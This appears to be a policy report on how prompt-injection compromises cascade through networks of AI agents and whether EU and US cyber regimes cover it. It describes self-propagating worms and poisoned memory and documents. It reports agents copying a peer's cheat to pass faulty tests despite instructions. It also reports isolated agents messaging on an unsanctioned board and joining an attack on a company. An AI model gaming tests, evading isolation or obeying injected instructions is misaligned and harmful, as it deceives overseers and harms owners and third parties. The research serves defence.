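# Systemic cyber risk mandates and security cascades among AI agents

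## Systemic cyber risk, AI agents and the three regimes

Systemic cyber risk is the risk that a cyber incident disrupts a whole system, such as finance, and not only the organisation hit first. Regulators have worked on it for about a decade, focusing mostly on banks, power companies and widely used software. AI agents add a new kind of connection between organisations. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans, uses tools and acts with little human intervention. Agents increasingly read each other's output and call each other as tools, so an attacker who takes over one may reach others that trust it.

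Three regimes already deal with security failures that spread: the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU's NIS2 Directive, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). None of them was created with AI agents in mind. The question is whether these regimes already cover a compromise that spreads from agent to agent, would have to be amended to cover it, or should leave it to a separate mandate.

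### The parts of an AI agent

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines an agent as a system that takes in information from its environment, keeps track of its state over many turns, makes and carries out plans, and changes its environment through tools or messages to other agents. An attacker who fools an agent can therefore make it pay an invoice or delete a file, whereas a fooled chatbot only produces bad text.

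Four parts of an agent matter for security. The central one is the model, which reads text and determines what the agent does next. The model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is working on together as text, and it can treat the material as instructions. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions where an agent will read them, so that the agent follows them. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, traces prompt injection to this confusion between material and instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with CISA, the US National Security Agency and the Canadian, New Zealand and British cyber security centres. In the guidance's example, a phishing email carries instructions meant for the agent that monitors the inbox, and the agent downloads malware.

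Tools are the programs an agent can call, such as a web search, a payment system or a mail server. Whatever a tool returns goes into the text the model reads, so a malicious web page or a rigged tool can also inject instructions. Memory holds what the agent keeps, from the current conversation to records that last for months. An attacker who plants text there can influence later, unrelated sessions.

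An agent's permissions determine which systems it can access, and so how much damage it can do if hijacked. The Australian Signals Directorate illustrates this with a hypothetical company whose procurement agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's access, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step.

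### Agent networks and security cascades

An agent network is a set of agents that exchange messages, files, memory or tools, within one organisation or across several. The procurement agent and the agents that rely on it form a small network inside one company. If the procurement agent also sends purchase orders to suppliers' agents, the compromise can spread to firms that never installed the faulty tool and may not know it exists.

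A security cascade is a compromise that passes from agent to agent and harms parties beyond the first victim. In the most worrying form, a self-propagating attack, each compromised agent passes the malicious instructions on to others, and the attacker need do nothing after the first infection. (The experiments that test how readily real agents do this come in the next section.)

Agents can also fail in a chain without an attacker. For example, one agent invents a fact, a second accepts it, and a third acts on it. The Australian Signals Directorate groups such errors with hostile attacks under cascading failure, which makes sense for a company trying to keep its systems running. The difference can matter to a regulator, because a security law may treat an intrusion and a mistake differently. "Security cascade" here covers only chains that begin with a compromise.

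### Spread and common exposure

Many organisations can fail together because a failure spreads from one to the next, or because something they all depend on breaks. Two incidents, neither involving AI agents, show the difference.

On 27 June 2017, malware later named NotPetya began disabling computers in Ukraine. It entered through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian firms used to send tax information to the government and that had about 400,000 users, according to the ESRB's *Systemic cyber risk* (2020). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) of six Russian military intelligence officers alleges that the attackers gained access to M.E.Doc's code and altered three of its updates between April and June. On 27 June, according to the indictment, they rerouted traffic from the update server to a machine they controlled in France, and for a little over three hours, computers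 that requested an update received the malware. The department's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* states that these are accusations, and no court has tested them.

After that, NotPetya spread without M.E.Doc. From each infected computer, it searched the network for others and broke into them using stolen login credentials or known Windows flaws. Patching did not fully protect a company, because the malware could take passwords from one unpatched computer and use them to enter patched ones (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020, *Pirates without Borders*). NotPetya encrypted files and displayed a ransom note, but the attackers could not restore the files of anyone who paid.

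The malware reached Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, through a connection to another organisation's infected network. Going by the times in the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, this happened about two hours after the malware was first delivered through M.E.Doc. The group lost cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for about a week.

The damage also spread through trade to firms whose computers still worked. Crosignani and colleagues identified eight listed companies that NotPetya hit directly, including the shipping line Maersk, which lost about $300 million, and the drug maker Merck, which lost about $670 million. They estimated that these companies' customers lost $7.3 billion, four times the direct losses. Customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most. The study found no significant harm to the suppliers of the firms hit, or to the customers of their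 customers.

The ESRB concludes that NotPetya was not systemic for finance, at least outside Ukraine, because no major financial institution or market elsewhere felt an impact. It adds that the incident only narrowly fell short. Maersk seems to have recovered its data thanks to a single server that happened to be offline, and an attack on banks in a global financial centre would have had much larger repercussions. An incident can therefore cost billions, cross borders in hours and disrupt hospitals without causing the level of harm that a financial-stability body exists to prevent.

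A routine software update, not an attack, caused the outage of 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent the content update to its software on Windows computers. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) explains that the software expected 20 input fields but the update supplied 21. The mismatch made the software read memory it should not have, and the computers crashed. A later review found that no attacker could have exploited the bug.

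Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number of affected devices at 8.5 million, less than one percent of all Windows machines. The outage still grounded flights, forced broadcasters off air and cut customers off from healthcare and banking services (Insurance Journal, 2024). Microsoft attributed the wide effect to the use of CrowdStrike by enterprises that run many critical services.

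CrowdStrike sent the faulty file to each machine separately, and no crashed computer made another one crash. The machines at risk were those that had a recent version of the software and were online during a 78-minute window, going by the times in Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*. Computers running Linux or macOS did not use the file and kept working, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. This is an example of common exposure, in which many organisations depend on the same software, provider or model, so that one flaw affects all of them.

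Common exposure worries people who think about whole systems because it can make many organisations fail at once. Suppose each of 1,000 hospitals has a one percent chance of losing its computers on a given day. If the failures are independent, about ten hospitals go down and their neighbours can take the patients. If all 1,000 depend on one product that fails with the same probability, nothing happens on 99 days out of 100, and every hospital goes down on the remaining day. The expected number of failures per day is ten in both cases, and no hospital can see the difference by looking only at its own risk.

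Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, apply this reasoning to AI agents. The two Federal Reserve economists model a population of agents that share one underlying model and show that adding agents does not diversify away the risk from a flaw in that model. They analyse contagion between agents separately, with its own conditions and remedies. Their numbers are illustrative, and nobody has yet calibrated such a model to real deployments, so the work supports the distinction between the two risks but does not establish the size of either.

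The remedies differ too. Cutting connections between networks helped against NotPetya, but cutting links between customers would have protected no one in the CrowdStrike outage. A staged release would have helped, and CrowdStrike has since introduced one and given customers more control over when updates arrive.

Real incidents can combine the two mechanisms. NotPetya began with a common exposure, the M.E.Doc software, and then spread by itself. Agent networks could well do the same. If thousands of agents run on one model, a single injected text that works on one of them may work on most of the others, and it can spread through the links between them. A regime might miss this spread if it monitors only large providers, or miss the shared model if it monitors only individual companies.

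### Three regimes and five questions

A mandate is the legal statement of what a public body must protect and what powers it has to do so. A mandate's perimeter is the set of organisations, products or activities it covers.

The ESRB is the EU body that oversees risks to the financial system as a whole. The EU created it in 2010, after the financial crisis. It can issue warnings and recommendations but cannot give binding orders to a bank or a software company.

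NIS2 is a 2022 EU directive that member states write into their national law. It obliges organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure to manage their cyber risks and to report serious incidents. National authorities enforce it.

CISA is a US federal agency that coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure, meaning the systems and assets whose loss would seriously weaken the country's security, economy, health or safety. Private companies own much of that infrastructure, and CISA works with them largely through advice and shared information.

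A board, a law and an agency are awkward things to compare. Five questions put them on the same footing:

1. What harm does the regime protect against? NotPetya cost companies billions without endangering global finance, so the answer decides whether a similar event counts at all.
2. Whom does it cover? The weak point may be a small supplier, as M.E.Doc's maker was, or the developer of a model that many agents share.
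3. What must organisations report? A hijacked agent may cause no outage and leave ordinary-looking logs.
4. What threshold triggers action? Fifty companies may each suffer a loss too small to report, from what is really one event.
5. What can the body order? Containing a cascade might mean disconnecting agents, withdrawing a tool or changing a model, perhaps within minutes.

Some official guidance already leans towards the existing frameworks. In guidance co-written with CISA and others, the Australian Signals Directorate calls AI systems "fundamentally IT systems" and tells organisations to handle their security within established cyber security practice. It also acknowledges that governance mechanisms designed for people do not always work for autonomous agents. The guidance covers how a company should organise its defences. A company can follow all of it and still have no way of knowing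 that a supplier's agent was hijacked an hour ago. The law determines whether a public body has the duty to find out and the power to act.

Financial supervisors may also be paying more attention to one of the two mechanisms. *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (2026), a paper on how the compromise of an AI vendor could spread through the banking system, reports that the structural features that concern them most are dependence on third parties and concentration in cloud services. Both involve reliance on a provider, which is closer to the CrowdStrike case than to a chain of agents passing on a message.

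The five answers give a way to choose between the three outcomes. A regime needs guidance at most if its harm, perimeter, reports, threshold and powers all cover an agent cascade. If one or two of them do not, for instance because the regime leaves out a class of provider or counts losses company by company, an amendment could fix the gap. A new mandate is justified only if there is a serious harm that all three regimes would miss and that no modest change to any of them would cover.

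## How a compromise passes from one AI agent to the next

To spread through a network of agents, a compromise must get into each agent, stay there and reach the next one. Most of the recent experiments on this use OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own computers to run an AI agent. The agent stays on in the background, exchanges messages on services such as Telegram and WhatsApp, runs commands and edits files. OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026, according to *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026).

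### Entry, persistence and transmission

An attacker can compromise an agent by prompt injection, for example through a group chat, a web page, a report or an add-on's setup notes. The attacker needs neither a password nor a software flaw, because the agent can mistake material it reads for instructions. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call this confusion "instruction boundary collapse" in *LLM agents security duality*. In OpenClaw, the confusion extends to a stranger's chat message, which the model receives together with the owner's requests and the agent's settings.

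Injected text normally disappears when the conversation ends, unless the agent copies it into a file. OpenClaw agents keep their role, working rules and memories in plain text files, which the framework loads at the start of a session without checking who wrote them. An agent that adds an attacker's instructions to its rules may therefore follow them again in later sessions. Zhang and colleagues restarted infected agents five times in each of 90 trials, and no agent ever removed the injected text on its own.

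Zha and Wang (2026) argue in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* that reading a poisoned file back is more dangerous than writing it. The file does nothing until an agent loads it while able to send messages or run commands. Many agents wake at set intervals and read a file that lists their tasks, so instructions hidden in that file take effect without further action by the attacker or anyone else.

The infected agent can then pass the instructions on in a message, in a document it writes for someone, or through a shared tool or add-on that it recommends. It can also pass them to a sub-agent, a helper that it creates for part of a task. A link or an add-on stays identical however many agents pass it on. But when agents retype the instructions, they paraphrase them, drop details and soften the tone, so the attack tends to weaken with each agent it passes through.

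### Why agents trust other agents

An agent network is useful only if its members act on each other's work. An agent that requests sales figures from another has to use the figures it gets, and an agent that receives a task has to carry it out. Designers also built many personal agents for a single owner and assumed that every chat message came from someone entitled to give orders. Zha and Wang point out that this assumption fails once the owner adds the agent to a group channel with other people and agents.

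Misplaced trust does the most damage when agents have different permissions. In one of Zha and Wang's tests, an infected agent that could only handle files and messages passed the attacker's instructions to an agent that could also run commands and access the network. The second agent carried them out with its wider permissions, and the attacker never had to contact it directly. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* traces all the attacks it covers on agents' tools to some kind of misplaced trust.

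It is harder to establish that agents trust other agents more than they trust outside text. Researchers mostly infer this from how the software works. Experiments by Zhang and colleagues allow a rough comparison. In some trials an infected agent sent the instructions itself, and in others it sent a link to a web page that contained them. With the model Minimax-M2.5, the attack succeeded 96% of the time when the agent sent the instructions itself and 66% of the time when it sent the link. With GLM-5 the rate was 39% either way, and with Kimi-K2.5 the link worked slightly more often. The comparison is only rough because the link also came from another agent. On this evidence, the extra trust varies by model and may be absent in some.

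### The first demonstrations

In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi presented Morris II, an attack that spread among AI email assistants. The assistants stored incoming mail in a searchable archive and drew on it when drafting new messages, so text from a malicious email could end up in an outgoing message and then in the next assistant's archive. Zhang and colleagues note that the assistants were simplified and ran in a test environment, and that the spread stopped once an assistant no longer retrieved the malicious email.

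Prompt Infection, which Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari published the same year, spread directly through messages between agents and did not need an archive, according to the review of earlier work in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026). The 2024 studies established that injected text can copy itself, but not whether it could persistently compromise the agent software that people actually use.

### Worms in working agent software

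Zhang and colleagues tested this on an unmodified version of OpenClaw. They ran several agents on one machine, connected through a simulated chat channel. One agent started out infected, and the researchers left the agents to interact. They counted an attack as successful only if the instructions entered the next agent's files, took effect after a restart and appeared in that agent's later messages to others.

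Across 2,250 trials with five models, 63% of attacks succeeded, with rates ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. Attacks using malicious add-ons, which the infected agent recommended to newcomers, succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 55% for instructions sent as text and 51% for links to web pages. GLM-5 resisted most attacks by link or text but accepted 90% of those using add-ons. OpenClaw's add-on marketplace scans for malware but does not require anyone to review the code.

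An infected agent could try up to three times, which also raised the success rate. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the rate rose from 54% on the first attempt to 78% within three. Agents that work together every day would give an attacker many more chances.

The researchers also followed 90 chains of infection, up to a limit of five agents each. Chains that used add-ons reached 4.8 agents on average, those that used links 4.1, and those that used retyped text 3.0. Without the limit, the first two averages would probably have been higher.

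The tests of defences suggest that a cascade could be hard to detect. Blocking commands stopped the harmful actions, but the malicious instructions still entered the agents' files and went out in their messages. A company could therefore see no suspicious commands on its own systems while its agent spread the attack to its customers' agents. Written warnings in the agents' instructions helped only partly, with the most specific ones lowering the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%. A sandbox, which runs an agent's tools in a sealed-off space and discards the changes afterwards, stopped the attack in every trial because the malicious instructions never reached the agent's permanent files.

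The 63% figure may not hold outside the test. The test channel was quiet, whereas a real one has other traffic and people who might notice something odd. None of the five models tested came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

Other frameworks share OpenClaw's weakness. Zhang and colleagues adapted the attack to Hermes Agent, an independently developed framework with a security scanner for add-ons, and it succeeded in 57% of trials. Zha and Wang tested three frameworks, which they leave unnamed while the developers work on fixes. In each one, a single message led to a chain of three infected agents without further human action. A three-agent chain also crossed from one framework to another without adaptation. Instructions in plain language can pass between agents that have no code in common, unlike NotPetya, which could infect only computers running Windows.

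Zha and Wang mostly report whether an attack worked at all, so their study provides little evidence of how often one would succeed. The two models they compared, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, complied every time, but both are well behind those in use in late 2026. Their tests of permissions are more informative. An agent that could not send messages stayed infected but passed nothing on, and an agent that could not write files passed the instructions on but did not keep them. Preventing both persistence and spread required removing both abilities, but an agent with neither can do little of its normal work.

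### Spread through ordinary documents

A compromise can spread between agents that have no direct contact. *Share-Borne AI Virus* describes simulated workplaces and households in which each person has a private assistant, and the assistants cannot message each other. People ask their assistants to read reports, write notes and edit files, and then share the results. The researchers planted malicious instructions in one document. An assistant that read it could store the instructions in its memory and later write them into an unrelated document, which someone else's assistant would then read.

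The researchers ran 36 such simulations twice with each of four models. Each had 3 to 12 assistants, all in OpenClaw. They also ran three simulations with 30 assistants and three poisoned documents.

| Model | Assistants that took up the attacker's goal | Runs in which a chain reached a fourth assistant | Assistants reached in the larger simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% | 60–80% |
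| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 44% | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 76% | 90–100% |

The longest chains in the larger simulations reached eight assistants. The attack spread no further mainly because clean assistants rarely came across a poisoned document. Those that read one adopted the attacker's goal 69% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

Spread was uneven. In the larger simulations, 53% of infected assistants infected no one, while the most active fifth caused 69% of all transmissions. One document kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and caused 22 of the 30 infections in its run, either directly or through later copies. Wiping an assistant's memory does not end this kind of outbreak, because the next poisoned document the assistant reads can infect it again. Someone would have to find the documents, which may by then be in several organisations'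 files.

These results assume that the attacker runs an outside service. The infected assistants sent each new document to this service, which put a clean copy of the instructions back in. When assistants had to reproduce the instructions from memory, the text degraded at every step. A company that limits which outside addresses its assistants can contact would block the stronger version of the attack, but OpenClaw sets no such limit by default.

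Stronger models made the attack expensive but not impossible. The researchers needed 4,002 development runs to find instructions that spread among assistants using GPT-5.6 Luna. They gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost. By then, about a fifth of attacks reached a second assistant. A well-funded attacker could presumably have continued.

### Sub-agents that inherit a compromise

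In the cases so far, a model had to accept the attacker's instructions at every step. When an agent creates a sub-agent, the software can copy those instructions itself. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) examines this process in OpenClaw, Hermes and a third framework, Agent Zero. In OpenClaw, a sub-agent can receive its parent's complete working state, including the chat history and tool settings. It also gets nearly all available tools, whatever its task. If every new sub-agent receives its parent's full memory, instructions injected into the first agent reach the sub-agents at every level below it.

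A sub-agent works from a copy of its parent's memory made when the sub-agent was created. If the owner later finds the injected text and deletes it from the parent, sub-agents that are already running keep the old version and may continue to act on it. Cai and colleagues also found that one sub-agent could shut down another, possibly the one doing the safety checks. They built working demonstrations on a standard OpenClaw installation and confirmed them with models from five other vendors, so the flaws seem to lie in the framework rather than in a particular model.

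Not every framework has all of these flaws. Hermes and Agent Zero create only sub-agents with a single task and a fixed starting text, so an injected instruction reaches a sub-agent only if it is in what the parent hands over.

Parent agents and their sub-agents usually have the same owner, so inheritance mainly spreads a compromise within one organisation. It also makes the clean-up harder, and any sub-agent that sends something outside the organisation can pass the compromise to others.

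### Spread by persuasion

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied a weaker kind of transmission, in which one agent persuades others to adopt a belief and pass it on. They put six agents to work on a shared coding project and gave one of them a cause to promote. The causes ranged from whale welfare to AI supremacy over humans. Harmful causes spread less well than harmless ones. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 took up AI supremacy, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not.

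In a second set-up, agents met in pairs and lost their conversation history after each meeting, so a belief could survive only in their files. Some beliefs lasted through ten meetings. Many changed along the way, and the altered versions spread just as well as the originals. For example, a message about American dominance turned into a note about the computer systems the agents ran on. This drift would seriously hinder an attacker who wants a precise action at the far end of a chain. The most effective attacks avoided it by having each agent copy the text word for word.

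A short warning in the agents' instructions stopped nearly all of this spread, whereas warnings only reduced the attacks in AgentWorm. This is probably because a request to join a cause is easy to recognise, while the AgentWorm instructions looked like routine setup. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited. That seems fair for open persuasion, but the conclusion does not apply to instructions that look like ordinary work.

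### Spread without an attacker

Bad behaviour can also spread among agents that nobody has hijacked. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on cheating with six commercial models. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. Every agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test and told agents to report any task they could not complete. Agents in teams could also read a record of their teammates' submissions, labelled to show whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected each one.

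Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had passed the check, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Cheating also started without a planted example. In new teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this first-round cheating to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests counted as accepted.

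Catching the cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw the cheats in the record went on to cheat. Cheating also carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Agents who had been shown an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated 70% of the time on the second, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%. Most of the effect therefore seems to depend on the conversation itself, so resetting an agent may remove much of it.

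Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Copying does not explain all of this, because some agents cheated before any of their neighbours had. In a separate test, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, although they had seen no cheating. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

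Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early. When an unlabelled record included one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat reduced that to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

The results also bear on whether agents trust their peers more than other text, and they suggest that approval mattered more than authorship. Showing a lone agent a working cheat with no named author raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, and naming an accepted teammate as the author made no difference. However, agents copied a teammate's cheat somewhat more often than the same cheat presented as their own earlier attempt (84 of 84 cases against 72).

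The results differed sharply between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. All the tasks were programming problems with one broken test, so the rates may not hold for agents that handle invoices or medical records.

This behaviour spreads through the same shared records as a security cascade, but it is not one in the sense used here because nobody broke in. A monitor that looks for intruders would miss it. Agents have also organised themselves outside a planned experiment. METR (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and that 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

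### What is known from deployed systems

The conditions for a cascade exist outside the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues collected OpenClaw configuration files that users had published on the code-sharing site GitHub. Of the 82 they could read, 51 required callers to prove their identity, but none turned on the sandbox that stopped the attack in the tests. An identity check does not help against instructions that arrive in a conversation the agent has already joined. People who publish their settings may not be typical users, so the share of all users who turn on the sandbox could be higher than zero.

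Many OpenClaw agents also use Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *Form Without Function* (2026) explains that an agent joins by installing an add-on, which makes it fetch a file from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follow the instructions in it. An intruder who changed that file could reach every participating agent within about half an hour, without any agent infecting another. The shared file is a common exposure, much like the M.E.Doc software updates that delivered NotPetya.

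Agents on Moltbook can read many posts that might influence them. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) analysed 39,026 posts and classed 18.4% as containing language that might prompt another agent to act. The study used a word list to identify this language, so the figure includes harmless advice. It also measures only what agents could read, not how they responded. Some Moltbook posts were plainly hostile. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites Riegler and Gautam, who counted 506 posts containing prompt injections aimed at AI readers within 72 hours.

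Coding agents are another possible route, because they install software that strangers wrote and produce software that others install. Cawley (2026) reports in *Top AI tools such as OpenClaw and Github Copilot can be hijacked* that researchers found nine popular AI platforms vulnerable to an attack that exploits false information the models make up. The attack could turn the affected machines into a botnet, a group of computers under one attacker's control, though the finding does not describe an actual botnet.

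OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that GPT-Red, its internal system for finding attacks, had discovered prompt injections that agents copied into their own emails and files (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). OpenAI saw no effect outside its simulations.

Observers have seen hostile text, unprotected agents and shared points of failure in systems that people use. The studies described here show the complete chain, in which an attacker's instructions enter one agent and pass through others, only in test environments. That is weak evidence that no such chain has occurred elsewhere, because an infected agent may run no suspicious command and its messages can look like routine work. The people affected by a small cascade might never recognise it.

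## When a compromise dies out and when it spreads widely

A hijacked agent may infect no others, or it may start a chain that reaches most of a network. The outcome depends mainly on the reproduction number, R, the average number of agents that one compromised agent compromises in a population not yet affected. Epidemiologists use the same measure for diseases.

### The simplest model

Suppose a compromised agent has contact with k other agents before someone cleans it up, and passes the compromise to each with probability p. Then

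R = k × p.

One compromised agent leads to R others on average, those lead to R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, each step adds fewer cases on average than the last, and the expected total, counting the first agent, is 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R). The total is two cases when R is 0.5 and ten when R is 0.9, so a small increase in R adds many more cases when R is close to 1.

If R is above 1, each round of infections tends to be larger than the last until the attack runs short of clean agents. Let z be the share of agents that a large outbreak finally reaches. Over the whole outbreak, the average agent receives R × z successful transmissions, counting any that arrive after it is already compromised. If these fall at random, the chance of receiving none is exp(−R z). Only agents that receive none escape, so

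z = 1 − exp(−R z).

Solving this by trial and error gives z = 0.58 for R = 1.5, z = 0.80 for R = 2 and z = 0.94 for R = 3. Papadopoulos and colleagues express the same threshold in terms of contacts. They say an idea tends to spread exponentially if each agent meets more than 1/p others.

### A worked example

Success rates from a security test can stand in for p. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) attacked a system of six agents that analysed financial documents. They tried 14 kinds of attack, with 50 versions of each, on three models and reported the highest success rate among the three. When only written rules protected the agents, 31.2% of attacks made an agent act outside its permitted role. The success rate fell to 4.2% after they added four defences: signatures on messages between agents, filters on everything entering or leaving an agent, tool access limited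 to each agent's role, and a monitor for unusual message patterns.

Suppose each agent has eight contacts. Without the four defences, R is 8 × 0.312, or about 2.5, and a large outbreak reaches about 89% of agents. Roughly 6% of first infections still die out early, mostly because the first agent infects none of its eight contacts. With the defences, R is about 0.34, and one compromised agent leads to about 1.5 cases in total, including itself.

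The number of contacts matters as much as the defences. At a success rate of 31.2%, R exceeds 1 once each agent has four contacts. At 4.2%, it takes 24 contacts, and a procurement agent that deals with many suppliers' agents could easily have that many.

These rates come from a six-agent test and are only illustrative values of p. Paul and Nandy measured whether an agent broke its rules, not whether it then passed the attack on. The models date from 2024, and the test used a fixed set of messages, so an attacker who adapted to the defences would probably succeed more often. The 4.2% also differs slightly from the average of the paper's results for each type of attack, which is about 3.2%, but R is far below 1 with either figure.

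In the test, the success rate of attacks sent from one agent to another fell from 31% to 1.2% with all four defences, and the signatures contributed most to that drop. They may be less useful in a real cascade, because a signature prevents an outsider from faking a message, but a hijacked agent can sign its own messages.

### Reproduction numbers measured in a simulation

*Share-Borne AI Virus* reports values of R for its simulations with 30 assistants, calculated by tracing which assistant infected which. The table compares the sizes of the outbreaks with those given by the formula for z.

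| Model | R for assistants infected early | Share reached according to the formula | Share reached in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.3 | 44% | 60–80% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.6 | 63% | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 | 64% | 90–100% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.1 | 83% | 77–97% |

Most outbreaks were larger than the formula suggests. One reason is that each simulation started with three poisoned documents, not one. The number of clean assistants was also shrinking while the researchers counted, so the true R was probably somewhat higher than the measured value. The measured values are rough because each is based on only 19 to 30 infections, and a single assistant that infected 19 others raised the value for Kimi-K2.6.

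An outbreak with an R above 1 can still spread slowly. Infections grew steadily, by about one assistant every two time steps, because the attack spread only when people exchanged documents. Agents that message each other all day could infect one another much faster with the same R.

### Hubs

The simple model gives every agent the same number of contacts, but real networks often have hubs. Suppose 990 agents have 8 links each and another 10 have 200 each. The average is about 10 links, so with the defended success rate of 4.2%, the simple formula gives an R of about 0.4. However, the ten hubs hold a fifth of all link ends, so an attack that follows a link reaches a hub one time in five, and can then spread along the hub's 199 other links. Including this effect raises R to about 1.9, so defences that would contain an outbreak if every agent had about 10 links would fail in this network.

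The threshold can disappear in the extreme case, where most members of a network have few links and a handful have enormous numbers. According to *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions and infections spread through networks, even a very small p allows an epidemic if the number of links follows a power law with an exponent of 3 or less. Strictly, this holds only for infinitely large networks, and it is unclear how closely agent networks fit this model.

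The simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus* offer some evidence that hubs, the assistants that many others read, help an attack spread. The three assistants that spread the attack most infected 19, 16 and 12 others, and each was the most widely read in its run. But in the smaller simulations, measures such as the number of links per assistant did not predict how far the attack would spread. Those networks were random and had at most 12 members, so they had little room for hubs.

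Protecting hubs is also an effective way to limit spread. In the example with 1,000 agents, making the ten hubs immune would reduce R from 1.9 to about 0.2. A regulator that could protect only one percent of agents would lower R far more by choosing the hubs than by choosing agents at random.

### Clean-up and reinfection

The formula for z assumes that each agent can be compromised only once. In practice, an owner may clean an agent and see it infected again. Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, worked out what happens in that case. In their model, agents chat in random pairs, with one asking and the other answering. An infected asker infects a clean answerer with probability β, and each infected agent recovers with probability γ per round. The infected share c then changes according to

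dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc.

The first term counts new infections, halved because only askers infect others, and the second counts recoveries. R is β/(2γ). If β is at most 2γ, the infection dies out. Otherwise the infected share settles at 1 − 2γ/β, however few agents were infected at the start. With β at 0.5 and γ at 0.1, for example, R is 2.5 and the infection persists in 60% of agents indefinitely. Raising γ to 0.25 ends the infection, so faster clean-up can stop an outbreak even if the agents are no harder to fool.

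Gu and colleagues tested this with LLaVA-1.5, an early open model that can read images. They altered a picture so that agents that retrieved it from memory gave harmful answers and passed the picture to their next chat partner. In the largest simulation, they planted the picture in 1,024 of one million agents. Nearly all were infected after 27 to 31 rounds. Because the number of infected agents multiplies each round, a much larger population gives defenders little extra time. If every contact succeeds and no agent recovers, infecting a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million.

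In these simulations, agents recovered by forgetting, because each kept only its ten most recent pictures. In one setting, cutting the memory to two pictures still left 54% of agents infected after 16 rounds, down from 78%. The study is now mainly of historical interest because its models are long out of date and its written injections infected no agents, whereas the 2026 attacks on OpenClaw spread through text.

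Current agents seem to recover even less on their own. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, infected assistants showed no measurable forgetting over 15 time steps, so γ would be close to zero unless a person or another agent cleaned them up. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that agents warned about self-spreading ideas often persuaded an infected partner to delete the instructions.

It can also be hard to tell when an outbreak is over. In one run in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a chain of infections stopped for 23 time steps and then reached five more assistants, because poisoned documents were still in circulation. In another, an assistant read a poisoned document without taking up the attacker's goal, but three others read the same document later. Those three and the assistants downstream of them made up 25 of the run's 28 infections.

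### Messages that change along the way

The probability p can fall as a message passes from agent to agent. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tested a version of its attack without the outside service that restored the instructions. Infected assistants omitted the instructions from 32% of the documents they wrote at the first step, and from about 65% at the second and third. If nothing else changed, an R of 1.5 at the first step would drop to about 0.8, and the outbreak would fade. The later figures come from only a few dozen documents, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

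When agents copied messages word for word, as in the study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, the infection rate stayed roughly constant along the chain after a small initial drop. Spread also depended on where an agent saved the message. Agents that saved it in the file they load at start-up infected the next agent 55% of the time, compared with 17% for those that saved it elsewhere and often overlooked it later.

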